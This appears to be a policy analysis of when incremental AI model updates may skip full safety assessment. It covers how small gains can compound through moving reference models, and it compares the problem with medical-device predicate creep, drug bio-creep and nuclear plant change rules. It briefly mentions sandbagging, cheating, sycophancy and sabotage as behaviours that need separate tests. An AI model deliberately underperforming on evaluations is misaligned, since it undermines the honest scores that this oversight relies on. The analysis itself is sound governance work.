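The case for exemptions still holds when misuse depends on skill. A model that can't solve the hard steps in making a biological weapon can't solve them for an attacker who has removed every safeguard, and asking it a million times won't help much. Google DeepMind builds its thresholds on this idea. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* defines each one as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. If the definition is right, a model below the threshold can't cause that harm, however badly it behaves.

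Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* uses the same idea, relying on the finding that the more capable Gemini 3 Pro reached no threshold. Unlike the exemption of Claude Opus 4.1, Flash's exemption doesn't depend on Flash and Pro having the same safeguards.

The tools must also stay the same, and the ceiling must hold in each dangerous subject, because capability can jump in one subject without raising the average much. The ceiling limits some harms better than others. In cyberattacks, scale can partly make up for skill, since many copies of a moderately skilled model can attack thousands of poorly defended computers. A ceiling does almost nothing to limit sycophancy and careless cheating, which need hardly any skill.

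Defenders can reasonably answer that developers should test behaviour separately, because such tests take little work compared with uplift trials or weeks of expert questioning. Gray Swan, an outside company, has published results for 78 models. Google DeepMind's tests of 3.8 Flash show that a developer can waive a new assessment of catastrophic risk and still check conduct. In those tests, the rate of content-safety violations in languages other than English was 5.4 percentage points higher than for 3.7 Flash. Staff then reviewed the flagged answers and judged them overwhelmingly false alarms or minor.

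Quick tests find only the faults their designers thought of. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, and Google DeepMind listed none for cheating in September 2026. Developers therefore also need people who talk to each new version without a script, and a fast way to withdraw it.

### Which parts of an assessment a comparison can replace

A full assessment covers much more than capability. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers training, filters, monitoring after release, restricted access and outside testing, as well as threat analysis and tests against each threshold. The table shows whether a sound capability comparison can replace each main part of such an assessment.

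| Part of the assessment | Can a comparison replace it? |
| --- | --- |
| Uplift trials and expert tests of dangerous skills | Yes, if the new model is no more capable in that subject, has the same tools, and the reference model was below the threshold |
| Analysis of the routes to harm | Partly, if users, tools and uses have not changed |
| Tests of filters and resistance to jailbreaks | No, unless the reference model was safe without safeguards |
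| Tests of cheating, sycophancy and sabotage | No |
| Checks for deliberate underperformance | No, because the comparison itself relies on honest scores |
| Plans for access, monitoring and withdrawal | No, because they depend on how the developer releases the model |

A comparison with an assessed model can replace the most expensive parts of a full assessment, such as trials with human participants. Most of the parts it can't replace take days, and a developer can automate many of them. An exemption limited to dangerous-skill tests would therefore keep much of the saving developers want. Anthropic's version 2 policy waived the other parts as well.

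## Whether small increments can add up without assessment

Under some exemption rules, a developer can make a model many times more capable through a series of updates that are each too small to require a full assessment. This depends mostly on the reference model, which is the model each update is compared with. If the reference changes with every update, the gains can add up without limit, whereas a fixed reference limits the total gain to the margin the rule allows. Rules with a fixed reference still have gaps, and faster progress is widening some of them.

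### Luce's cups of coffee

Model C may be notably more capable than A even if C is not notably more capable than B and B is not notably more capable than A, because two gains that are each too small to count may be large enough together. In mathematical terms, "not notably more capable than" is not transitive, unlike "no more capable than".

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce analysed this pattern in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). He imagined someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. He placed 399 other cups between those two, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so has no preference between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

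Luce called this kind of ordering a semiorder. In its simplest form, every item x has a value u(x), and a person prefers x to y only if

u(x) − u(y) > 1

where 1 stands for the smallest difference the person notices. Preference is transitive, since two gaps larger than 1 add up to more than 2. Indifference is not, since the person misses a gap of 0.6 but notices two of them together.

Anthropic's version 2 rule has this structure if u is the logarithm of capability to base 4, so that a fourfold gain has size 1 and a 1.5-fold gain has size 0.29. The analogy fails in one respect, because a finer palate would let the drinker notice smaller steps, but better tests would not solve the developer's problem. The developer may know exactly how large a gain is and still exempt the model.

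### Ten updates of 1.5x

Suppose a developer has fully assessed one model and then releases ten updates, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the last. The margin is fourfold, and there is no time limit. The table shows some of the updates under each kind of reference.

| Update | Total gain since the first model | Moving reference: gain over the previous model | Fixed reference: gain over the last fully assessed model |
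| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x, exempt | 1.5x, exempt |
| 2 | 2.3x | 1.5x, exempt | 2.3x, exempt |
| 3 | 3.4x | 1.5x, exempt | 3.4x, exempt |
| 4 | 5.1x | 1.5x, exempt | 5.1x, full assessment |
| 5 | 7.6x | 1.5x, exempt | 1.5x, exempt |
| 8 | 26x | 1.5x, exempt | 5.1x, full assessment |
| 10 | 58x | 1.5x, exempt | 2.3x, exempt |

With a moving reference, the developer reaches 58 times the original effective compute without another full assessment. A fixed reference requires two full assessments in ten releases, and no exempt model has more than 3.4 times the effective compute of the last assessed model.

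Small increments can add up without the developer intending it. If it releases an update every two months, steps of 1.5x amount to about 11x a year, close to the 12x that Anthropic's older estimates imply without post-training. A company that wanted to exploit a moving reference could go much faster, because two steps of 3.9x make about 15x.

### Which existing rules allow this

| Rule | Reference model | Can small gains add up? |
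| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 2 | The last fully assessed model | Only to just under fourfold |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | The models in the latest Risk Report | Only until the total is "significant" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | All models with a public risk analysis | Yes, until the next Risk Report |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model that OpenAI updated or distilled | Yes, unless a test with a fixed pass mark catches them |
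| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The earlier version of the same model | Yes, if the earlier version was itself exempt |
| EU Code, stricter reading | A fully assessed model | Only to one "minor" increase |
| California's SB 53 | An "existing frontier model" | Yes, for modified versions |
| California's SB 1047, early text | Any exempt model | Only through measurement error or a change of tests |

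OpenAI's fixed scores are a useful backstop against gradual gains, but only for the updates that OpenAI tests.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 3.8 Flash with 3.7 Flash, which it had assessed in full, so there was not yet a chain of exemptions. A chain would begin if the company exempted a later version by comparing it with 3.8 Flash.

Under SB 53, the model that a developer modifies may itself be a modified version. If a developer updates a model ten times and no update substantially modifies the version before it, the developer could argue that none of them needs a transparency report. A developer can close this gap in its own framework by comparing each new version with the last one that had a report.

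### How much analysis should reset the comparison

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, a new model needs its own analysis only if it is significantly more capable than every model already analysed, which in practice means the strongest one. The rule is therefore weakest when a new strongest model receives a thin analysis and becomes the reference for the next model.

An analysis can be quite short. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is mostly about Mythos 5 and Model 2, and covers all other models in about a page (pp. 75–76). A page is probably enough for models weaker than those two, but the policy's wording would also allow a one-page analysis of a stronger model.

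Claude Mythos 5.1 is a more realistic case. Its system card, in September 2026, included a "preliminary assessment" by METR (2026) of the model's ability to do AI research. The assessment relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on trends and the capabilities of earlier models. METR also ran a few tests itself during ten business days of access. This is a sensible way to examine an incremental model quickly, and METR was open about the basis for its assessment. But if such an assessment also makes the model the new baseline for comparison, the next model's exemption will rest on an analysis that relied on earlier models.

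Anthropic's capability index shows how much this could matter. Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 each gained just under 5 points on the model before. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did judge significantly more capable, had scored about 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6. If 8 points is the yardstick, neither Fable update was significant alone, but together they gained 9.5. Both came after the period that the August Risk Report covers. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would have had to compare Fable 5.2 with the models in that report, whereas under version 3.4 it can compare it with the 5.1 models. (Anthropic may have recalculated the index during the year, so the comparison with Mythos Preview is rough.)

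B can reasonably replace A as the reference if the analysis of B contains enough new evidence to support its conclusion without the earlier analysis. Fresh tests of what B can do in each dangerous subject, with proper elicitation, would make B a safe reference. If the analysis relies only on B's resemblance to A and the finding that A was safe, the developer should keep comparing C with A.

### What a fixed reference leaves open

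A developer with a fixed reference can still release a model at 3.9 times the reference's effective compute, and then several more at the same level. None needs a full assessment until the time limit runs out, although all are well beyond anything experts have examined.

Post-training gains raise the worst case further, to 6.9x at Anthropic's old estimate of 3x a year. If these gains now compound twice as fast, at 9x a year, they would reach 3x in six months, and the combined gain could reach 12x.

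A developer may also not know whether a capability threshold lies inside the margin. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's admission that the "margin to the threshold is unclear" for automating an entry-level researcher's work. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests. On one task, speeding up code for AI chips, Anthropic's line was a 300-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with new supporting software, more than twice its result with the standard setup.

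Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Eleven thought it unlikely that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three thought it likely, and two thought it already could. When Anthropic contacted those five, each either had a different or easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company reported the final count as 0 of 16. Mowshowitz objects that the survey asked whether replacement was more likely than not, when the policy required Anthropic to rule it out. His objection is sound, because 16 people who each see a 10% chance would all answer no. Yet under the fourfold rule, still in force, the next model could have had almost four times the effective compute of Opus 4.6 and been exempt from full assessment.

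The first assessment may also be unsound, and then so is every exemption that relies on it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that deals with automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing. The conclusion covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so Anthropic was relying on the same weak argument for all of them.

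According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in its pilot report that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that the same assessment would apply to future models within a stated scope. Stating the scope in advance is better than deciding afterwards which models qualify, but it doesn't protect against an error in the original assessment.

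Such errors can stay hidden for a long time. Anthropic retroactively worsened an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding the eleven-month gap in its filters on contractors' conversations, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

Repeated assessments give a developer more chances to find its mistakes. If a full assessment has an 80% chance of detecting a dangerous ability, one assessment misses it 20% of the time, but three independent ones all miss it only 0.8% of the time. Real assessments are less independent, because the same team often uses the same tests, so the benefit would be smaller. Exemptions remove this benefit, because the developer relies on the first result every time.

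### Whether six months is still short enough

The time limit has to suit the pace of progress. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, a model reaches a margin of k after

12 × ln(k) / ln(g) months

Growth of 9x a year takes 7.6 months to reach 4x, and growth of 81x a year takes 3.8 months. Anthropic uses these two rates in a footnote to illustrate what it means by double the rate of progress, and doesn't present them as measurements.

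At 9x a year, the six-month limit in Anthropic's version 2 policy would come first. At 81x, the fourfold margin would come first, and the rule would still work, but the company would have to do a full assessment about three times a year. The current policy has no numerical margin, so the time between assessments matters more. Version 3.4 allows a model to wait seven months for the next Risk Report, during which the frontier would advance 3.6x at the slower rate and 13x at the faster one.

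METR's time horizons allow a similar calculation from measured progress. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every seven months, which makes 1.8x in six months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which makes 3.2x. To allow no more growth than six months did at the old rate, the limit would have to fall to about three months. (A tripling of the time horizon is not the same as a tripling of effective compute, so these figures can't stand in for the ones above.)

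The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 3.6-month doubling time is off by 10%, the horizon grows by between 2.9x and 3.6x in six months. The uncertainty check could not test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which may have biased the results.

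Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. From June to October, OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly than the forecasts. If dangerous tasks are as messy as the work in those companies, six months may bring less new danger than benchmarks suggest. But some dangerous tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, have clear answers and are more like benchmark tasks.

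### METR's findings at Anthropic

The best evidence on how fast a single company is improving its models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on models, computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

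Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

The table applies these estimates to a fourfold margin. It makes two simplifying assumptions, that the old pace was 9x a year and that index points rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute.

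| Pace compared with before | Time to reach 4x | Gain in six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 (no acceleration) | 7.6 months | 3.0x |
| 1.1 (lowest estimate) | 6.9 months | 3.3x |
| 1.4 (with other developers' models) | 5.4 months | 4.7x |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 4.0 months | 8.1x |
| 2.9 (highest estimate) | 2.6 months | 24x |

On these assumptions, a model will outgrow a fourfold margin within six months if the acceleration is above about 1.3. Only the lowest estimate is below that.

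Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up its rivals. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. A time limit that suits today's pace might therefore be too long a year from now.

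Progress is also uneven, which a limit based on average growth can't allow for. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the index scores of eight models up to Opus 4.6, rising about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, equal to about five months of growth at that rate. It came only two months after Opus 4.6, when a six-month limit would still have had four months left. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was 1.0 point above the line, within the error bars.

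With so few models, the estimated acceleration depends heavily on where the faster trend is assumed to begin. Anthropic got a factor of 1.86 when it assumed the trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 when it assumed Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule out that interpretation. A regulator or outside tester who sees only released models may therefore notice an acceleration late.

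### An August finding close to the line

METR also examined the August Risk Report's conclusion on automated research. Anthropic's policy sets a capability threshold at "dramatic acceleration", meaning progress at twice the earlier rate for reasons that plausibly include AI. In the public report, the company said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version stated this conclusion less confidently. Its central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

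METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the threshold had been crossed by the time METR published. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

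The estimate was 1.97 and the threshold was 2, so even a slightly more capable successor could reach the threshold. The August finding that the threshold had not been reached could not safely be applied to such a model.

### Remedies and what they cost

A fixed reference is the least burdensome way to guard against small increments adding up without assessment. In the example of ten updates, it required two full assessments, both after the models had moved more than fourfold. However, the developer must keep the old model running and find tests that suit both models. This can be hard after a year of fast progress, because the new model may get nearly everything right on the tests that the old one took.

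A running total avoids that difficulty. The developer compares each update only with the one before, multiplies the gains since the last full assessment, and runs another full assessment when the product reaches the margin. With perfect measurement, this gives the same result as comparing each update with a fixed reference, but in practice the errors build up. If each comparison is off by 10% at random, the total after nine is off by about 30%, and if every comparison understates the new model's capability by 5%, the total after ten understates it by 40%. A simpler version, for a rule that relies on judgement like Anthropic's current one, would limit how many exemptions a company can grant in a row.

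Neither method helps when a capability threshold is less than a full margin away. For that, the margin has to shrink. One possible formula is

margin = d / r

where d is the distance to the threshold, as a multiple of effective compute, and r is a reserve for gains the measure misses. Take r as 1.7, which is six months of post-training at 3x a year. If the threshold is 6.8x away, the margin is 4, and if it is 3.4x away, the margin is 2. At 1.7x or less, every new model needs a full assessment. In the worst case a model uses up the whole margin and the whole reserve and only just reaches the threshold.

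This concentrates testing where the danger is, but that is also when a developer is closest to a valuable new ability and probably in the greatest hurry. It also requires an estimate of d, which Anthropic did not have for Opus 4.6. A cautious developer without one would allow no margin.

A shorter time limit needs no such estimate. At 1.9 times the old pace, a limit of 3.2 months allows as much progress as six months did before. If the ten updates in the example were two months apart, the shorter limit would require about six full assessments instead of two. Faster progress doesn't make assessments quicker to run, so the rushed testing that led Anthropic to give up its three-month schedule in 2024 could return. A company could run only automated tests and checks of post-training gains at the short interval, and run the slower trials only on models that exceed the margin.

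Random full assessments cost about as much as a fixed reference. If each exempt update has a one-in-five chance of being assessed, the developer will assess two in ten on average, but there is an 11% chance (0.8^10) that it assesses none of the ten. This makes random assessment a poor way to stop small increments from adding up. It can, however, reveal a faulty screening test or an error in the first assessment, which none of the other remedies is designed to do. Someone outside the developer should choose which model to assess, after the developer has recorded its screening result, so that the developer can't pick an easy case. The main drawback is commercial, since a trivial update could be delayed for a month without warning.

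Separate margins for biology, hacking and automated research catch slow gains in one domain as well as sudden jumps. If ten updates each improve only hacking, by 1.5x, a running total for hacking reaches the margin at the fourth update, while a total based on an average over many domains may never reach it. More comparisons mean more false alarms, but a developer can limit the extra work by fully assessing only the domain that exceeded its margin. A model that had improved only at hacking would not need a new biology trial.

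## Exemptions for small changes in medicine and nuclear power

Regulators of medical devices, drugs and nuclear plants have exempted small changes for decades. These systems are closer to capability-delta exemptions than the European transport rules that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* draws on, because each compares something new with something already approved. In American device regulation, each newly cleared device can serve as the reference for the next, and faults have passed down long chains of devices. Drug trials carry a similar danger, though their statistical rules reduce it. The reference for nuclear plants also changes over time, but the increase in radiation dose that operators may make without approval shrinks as the dose nears the legal limit.

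### Medical devices and their ancestors

Most new medical devices reach the American market by the 510(k) route. The manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on sale, known as the predicate. According to *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, this means the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. High-risk devices are supposed to go through premarket approval instead, which requires clinical trials.

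The FDA has allowed larger differences than this k = 1 rule permits on paper, where a chain of such comparisons should be harmless. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* reports that two key terms, "intended use" and "indications for use", lack a clear official definition, and that reviewers have applied them inconsistently. Over time the agency has cleared heavily altered devices, and even novel ones, as equivalent to old ones.

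Chains of predicates can be long. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate, which had predicates of its own, and so on back through about seven generations. The median mesh had 33 ancestors and one had 165. The true numbers are higher, because in 128 cases the public record did not identify a device's predicates.

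Ardaugh and colleagues (2013) traced the ancestry of DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant with a metal ball and socket. The FDA cleared it without a clinical trial, and DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. The implant's ancestors included hips sold before the 510(k) route began in 1976, among them metal-on-metal designs that surgeons had abandoned because they failed too often. The FDA normally cleared hips without trials. From 1976 to 1995 it cleared 701 hip devices through 510(k) and gave premarket approval to 34, according to *Improving the Postmarket Surveillance of Total Joint Arthroplasty Devices*.

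Even if every comparison in such a chain is accurate, the last device can be dangerous. Substantial equivalence shows only that a device adds no new hazard to those of its predicate, so the device can still have the predicate's faults. A recall does not automatically stop manufacturers from citing a device as a predicate. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites a finding that 4.3% of cleared devices relied on a predicate under an ongoing recall. Kadakia and colleagues (2023) found that devices whose predicates had undergone the most serious class of recall were more likely to undergo one themselves. Inherited faults could explain this, but the predicate and its descendant could also both be more likely to fail because they are a riskier kind of device.

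The EU Code of Practice handles this better on paper, with its six-month deadline for replacing a reference model that has lost its status.

### How much harm the 510(k) route has done

Most devices take the 510(k) route, so most recalls would involve it even if it were sound. Critics of the route still often point to recalls. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, reports that 80 of the 113 most serious American recalls from 2005 to 2009 involved devices cleared through 510(k).

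Recall rates look better for the 510(k) route. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) compared 28,556 devices cleared or approved from 2008 to 2017. Devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. Recalls are also fairly uncommon among some kinds of cleared device. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers recalled 6.2% of the 3,194 plastic surgery devices that the FDA cleared between 2008 and 2023, and that only 0.3% of the devices had a recall in the most serious class.

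Premarket approval is meant for the riskiest devices, so these figures don't show that clinical trials are useless. A failed heart valve would be more dangerous than a failed bandage, however well its maker tested the valve. To find out how much harm the exemption causes, researchers would have to compare similar devices that went through different routes. According to the systematic review, full review might have revealed some of the recalled devices' faults sooner, but the trials might have been too small to detect them.

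Defenders also argue that premarket approval is slower and more expensive, and that stricter rules could hold back better devices. This is a good argument for exempting low-risk products, but a weaker one for the high-risk devices that the FDA cleared by the same route. Between 2003 and 2007 the agency cleared 228 of 342 submissions for devices in its highest risk class, and congressional auditors concluded that it should either reclassify such devices or require premarket approval for them.

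The FDA has since tightened parts of the system. In 2016 it ordered manufacturers of metal-on-metal total hips to seek premarket approval, which removed one dangerous family of devices from the route. In 2023 it issued draft guidance that addressed inherited faults more generally. The guidance advised manufacturers to avoid predicates with design-related recalls or unresolved safety problems, but they don't have to follow it.

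AI developers can build a chain much faster. Anthropic released seven successors to Claude Opus 4 in less than a year and a half, as many generations as a typical mesh has behind it, although they were not a chain of exemptions because Anthropic fully assessed some of them. Counting repeat operations also reveals faulty hip implants, but nobody has an equally clear count of the harm that a model's dangerous abilities have made possible. If an AI regulator waited for evidence like the hip recall, developers could release many more generations in the meantime.

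### Drugs slightly worse than the last

A new drug that works slightly less well than the standard treatment may still be worth having if, for example, it is cheaper or has milder side effects. Researchers test such drugs in non-inferiority trials, which compare them with the standard treatment instead of a placebo. They set a margin in advance, the largest loss of effectiveness they will accept.

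Regulators derive two margins and use the narrower, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. One preserves part of the standard drug's advantage over a placebo, typically at least half. The other is the largest loss doctors would accept given the new drug's other benefits.

A series of these trials can lead to "bio-creep", in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next one (Beryl and Vach, 2011, *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*). Suppose drug A cures 40 more patients in every hundred than a placebo, and each new drug must keep at least half of its comparator's advantage. Drug B could cure 20 more than a placebo, drug C 10 and drug D 5, so D would keep only an eighth of A's advantage even though each drug met the requirement.

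Such a steep decline is unlikely if the trials are sound. A drug passes if its results rule out a loss larger than the margin, allowing for chance. Researchers usually set the test so that a drug exactly at the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing. The chance that B, C and D would all pass is therefore 0.025^3, or 1 in 64,000, though smaller declines are more likely.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated series of trials to find out when bio-creep happens. They varied how good the new drugs were, how researchers chose the comparator, and how the trials allowed for uncertainty about its effect. Bio-creep was rare except when the "constancy assumption" failed, meaning that the comparator no longer worked as well as it did in earlier trials. If bacteria have become resistant to an old antibiotic, for example, a useless new drug could match it.

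Badly run trials also raise the risk. If some patients in each group end up taking the other group's drug, the groups' results become more alike and an inferior drug looks better. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if only 10% of participants switch, the chance of wrongly passing a drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. If each trial has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a drug, the chance of three wrong passes in a row is 1 in 1,000, which is 64 times as high as it would be at 2.5%.

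Bio-creep has remedies. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the comparator's original placebo-controlled trials. In the example above, if researchers kept using A's trials to set the margin, those trials would work like a fixed reference, and C and D would also have to cure at least 20 more patients per hundred than a placebo. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* describes another remedy, for researchers who want to know how far they can shorten a treatment. They test all the candidate durations in one trial, so no shortened course becomes the standard for the next.

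AI developers could borrow the rule that an uncertain result counts against the applicant. Under that rule, a fourfold margin would not exempt the model in the earlier example, because its estimated gain of 3.2x could have been as high as 4.5x. Developers would also have a reason to measure more precisely, since a more precise test makes it easier for a truly similar model to qualify.

However, it would not protect against a biased test. Poor elicitation of the new model hides a difference in capability, much as patients who switch drugs during a trial hide a difference between the drugs. A larger test would then give a more precise but still wrong answer.

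The constancy assumption is also less likely to hold for AI than for most drugs, because better elicitation can change what the reference model can do. Drug researchers can use a placebo as a natural zero and count cures, but AI developers have no such zero to help them decide how large an increase on a capability index they can safely allow.

### Changes to nuclear plants

An American nuclear plant's licence is based on a safety analysis that describes the plant, the accidents that could happen there and the resulting radiation doses. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the operator can change the plant without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first if the change meets none of the eight criteria listed in the eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*. Four concern "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of accidents or equipment failures. Others cover new types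 of accident, limits on the barriers that contain radioactive material, and changes to the methods of analysis. The operator must record its reasons for each exempt change and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

Until 1999, operators needed approval for any change that might make an accident more likely or worse. The NRC explained in the Federal Register (1999) that strictly interpreting the rule's wording on likelihood had burdened the industry without clear safety benefits. It therefore allowed minimal increases without approval. For radiation doses, its guidance defined "minimal" as no more than 10% of the difference between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit.

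Suppose a plant's analysis predicts that an accident would give someone at the site boundary a thyroid dose of 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose), and the limit is 300. The distance is 275, so the first change may add 27.5 rem. That leaves 247.5, so the second may add only 24.75. If D is the original distance, the distance left after n maximal changes is

D × 0.9^n

Each change uses only a tenth of the remaining distance to the limit, so the dose never reaches it. After ten changes, about 35% (0.9^10) of the original distance remains. The table compares this with a rule under which every change could use 10% of the original distance.

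| Maximal changes | Share of the original distance used | Dose under the 10%-of-remaining rule | Dose if every change added 27.5 rem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 52.5 rem | 52.5 rem |
| 5 | 41% | 138 rem | 162.5 rem |
| 10 | 65% | 204 rem | 300 rem |
| 20 | 88% | 267 rem | 575 rem |

The rule is strict near the limit. In one of the NRC's examples, a change to a ventilation system would raise the calculated dose to control room staff from 4 to 4.5 rem, against a limit of 5 rem. The new dose would be legal, but the operator needs approval because the increase is half the difference between the old dose and the limit.

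The NRC's guidelines for its own reviewers set a lower ceiling for some accidents, such as 75 rem to the thyroid for an accident while handling fuel. An operator that started at 25 rem could make one change of the maximum size, to 52.5 rem, but a second would take it to 77.25 rem, so it would have to stop at 75 rem or ask for approval.

### The advisers' objection

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the new rule but thought the 10% figure was not sufficiently justified. In its letter, published as the NRC's *Proposed Final Rule* (1999), the committee asked how the agency would prevent frequent use of the rule from eroding safety margins. Some members thought the lower ceilings were enough protection, and some found the concern over the figure "overwrought".

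One member, Graham Wallis, pointed out in his own comments that repeated 10% cuts eventually reduce the margin to practically nothing. He thought the margins existed because predictions were uncertain, so it made sense to shrink them only if the uncertainty had fallen, and he knew of no argument that it had. His objection is sound. The formula keeps the calculated dose below the limit, but a plant that has used up 88% of its margin has little protection if the calculation is slightly too low. The lower ceilings do more to preserve a margin where they apply.

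The shrinking step applies to calculated doses, and the NRC did not set a comparable number for accident frequency. Wallis quoted an industry proposal to treat an increase of up to 10% in the estimated frequency as minimal. Ten such increases would multiply the frequency by 1.1^10, or about 2.6, and further increases would keep compounding. A fixed AI margin with a moving reference has the same problem. The NRC's guidance partly addressed the problem by requiring each accident to stay in its original frequency class, such as accidents not expected during the life of the plant.

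Operators generally can't make an increase look smaller by changing how they calculate it. They need approval to use a new method unless the NRC has already approved it for that purpose. They also need approval to change part of an existing method unless the results are cautious or essentially the same. In July 2026 the NRC proposed relaxing these rules. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, operators with an approved programme for checking their models could change some methods without asking first. They could also use estimates of the probability of reactor core damage to argue that an increase is minimal. The NRC hoped to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

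### A shrinking margin for AI

A developer could apply the same formula to effective compute, measuring distance in powers of ten. If a capability threshold lies at 100 times the current model's effective compute, the distance is two powers of ten. The first update may cover a tenth of that distance, a gain of 10^0.2, or about 1.6x. After ten updates of the maximum allowed size, the total gain is about 20x, and no number of updates reaches 100x, even with a moving reference.

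This depends on knowing where the threshold is. If it actually lies at 10x, the seventh exempt update crosses it, with a total gain of about 11x, which would take about 13 months at Anthropic's illustrative rate of 9x a year. The NRC's dose limits are numbers in a regulation, so an operator always knows how far away they are, whereas AI developers have to estimate their distance from the threshold.

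The NRC can also insist on a settled method of calculation because the physics of radiation doesn't change. AI tests have to be replaced as models improve, because they stop telling newer models apart. If developers needed approval for each replacement, they would soon be asking for it with almost every new model, but if no approval were required, they could choose tests that made the increase look small. One compromise would be to run the old and new tests on both models while the old test can still tell them apart.
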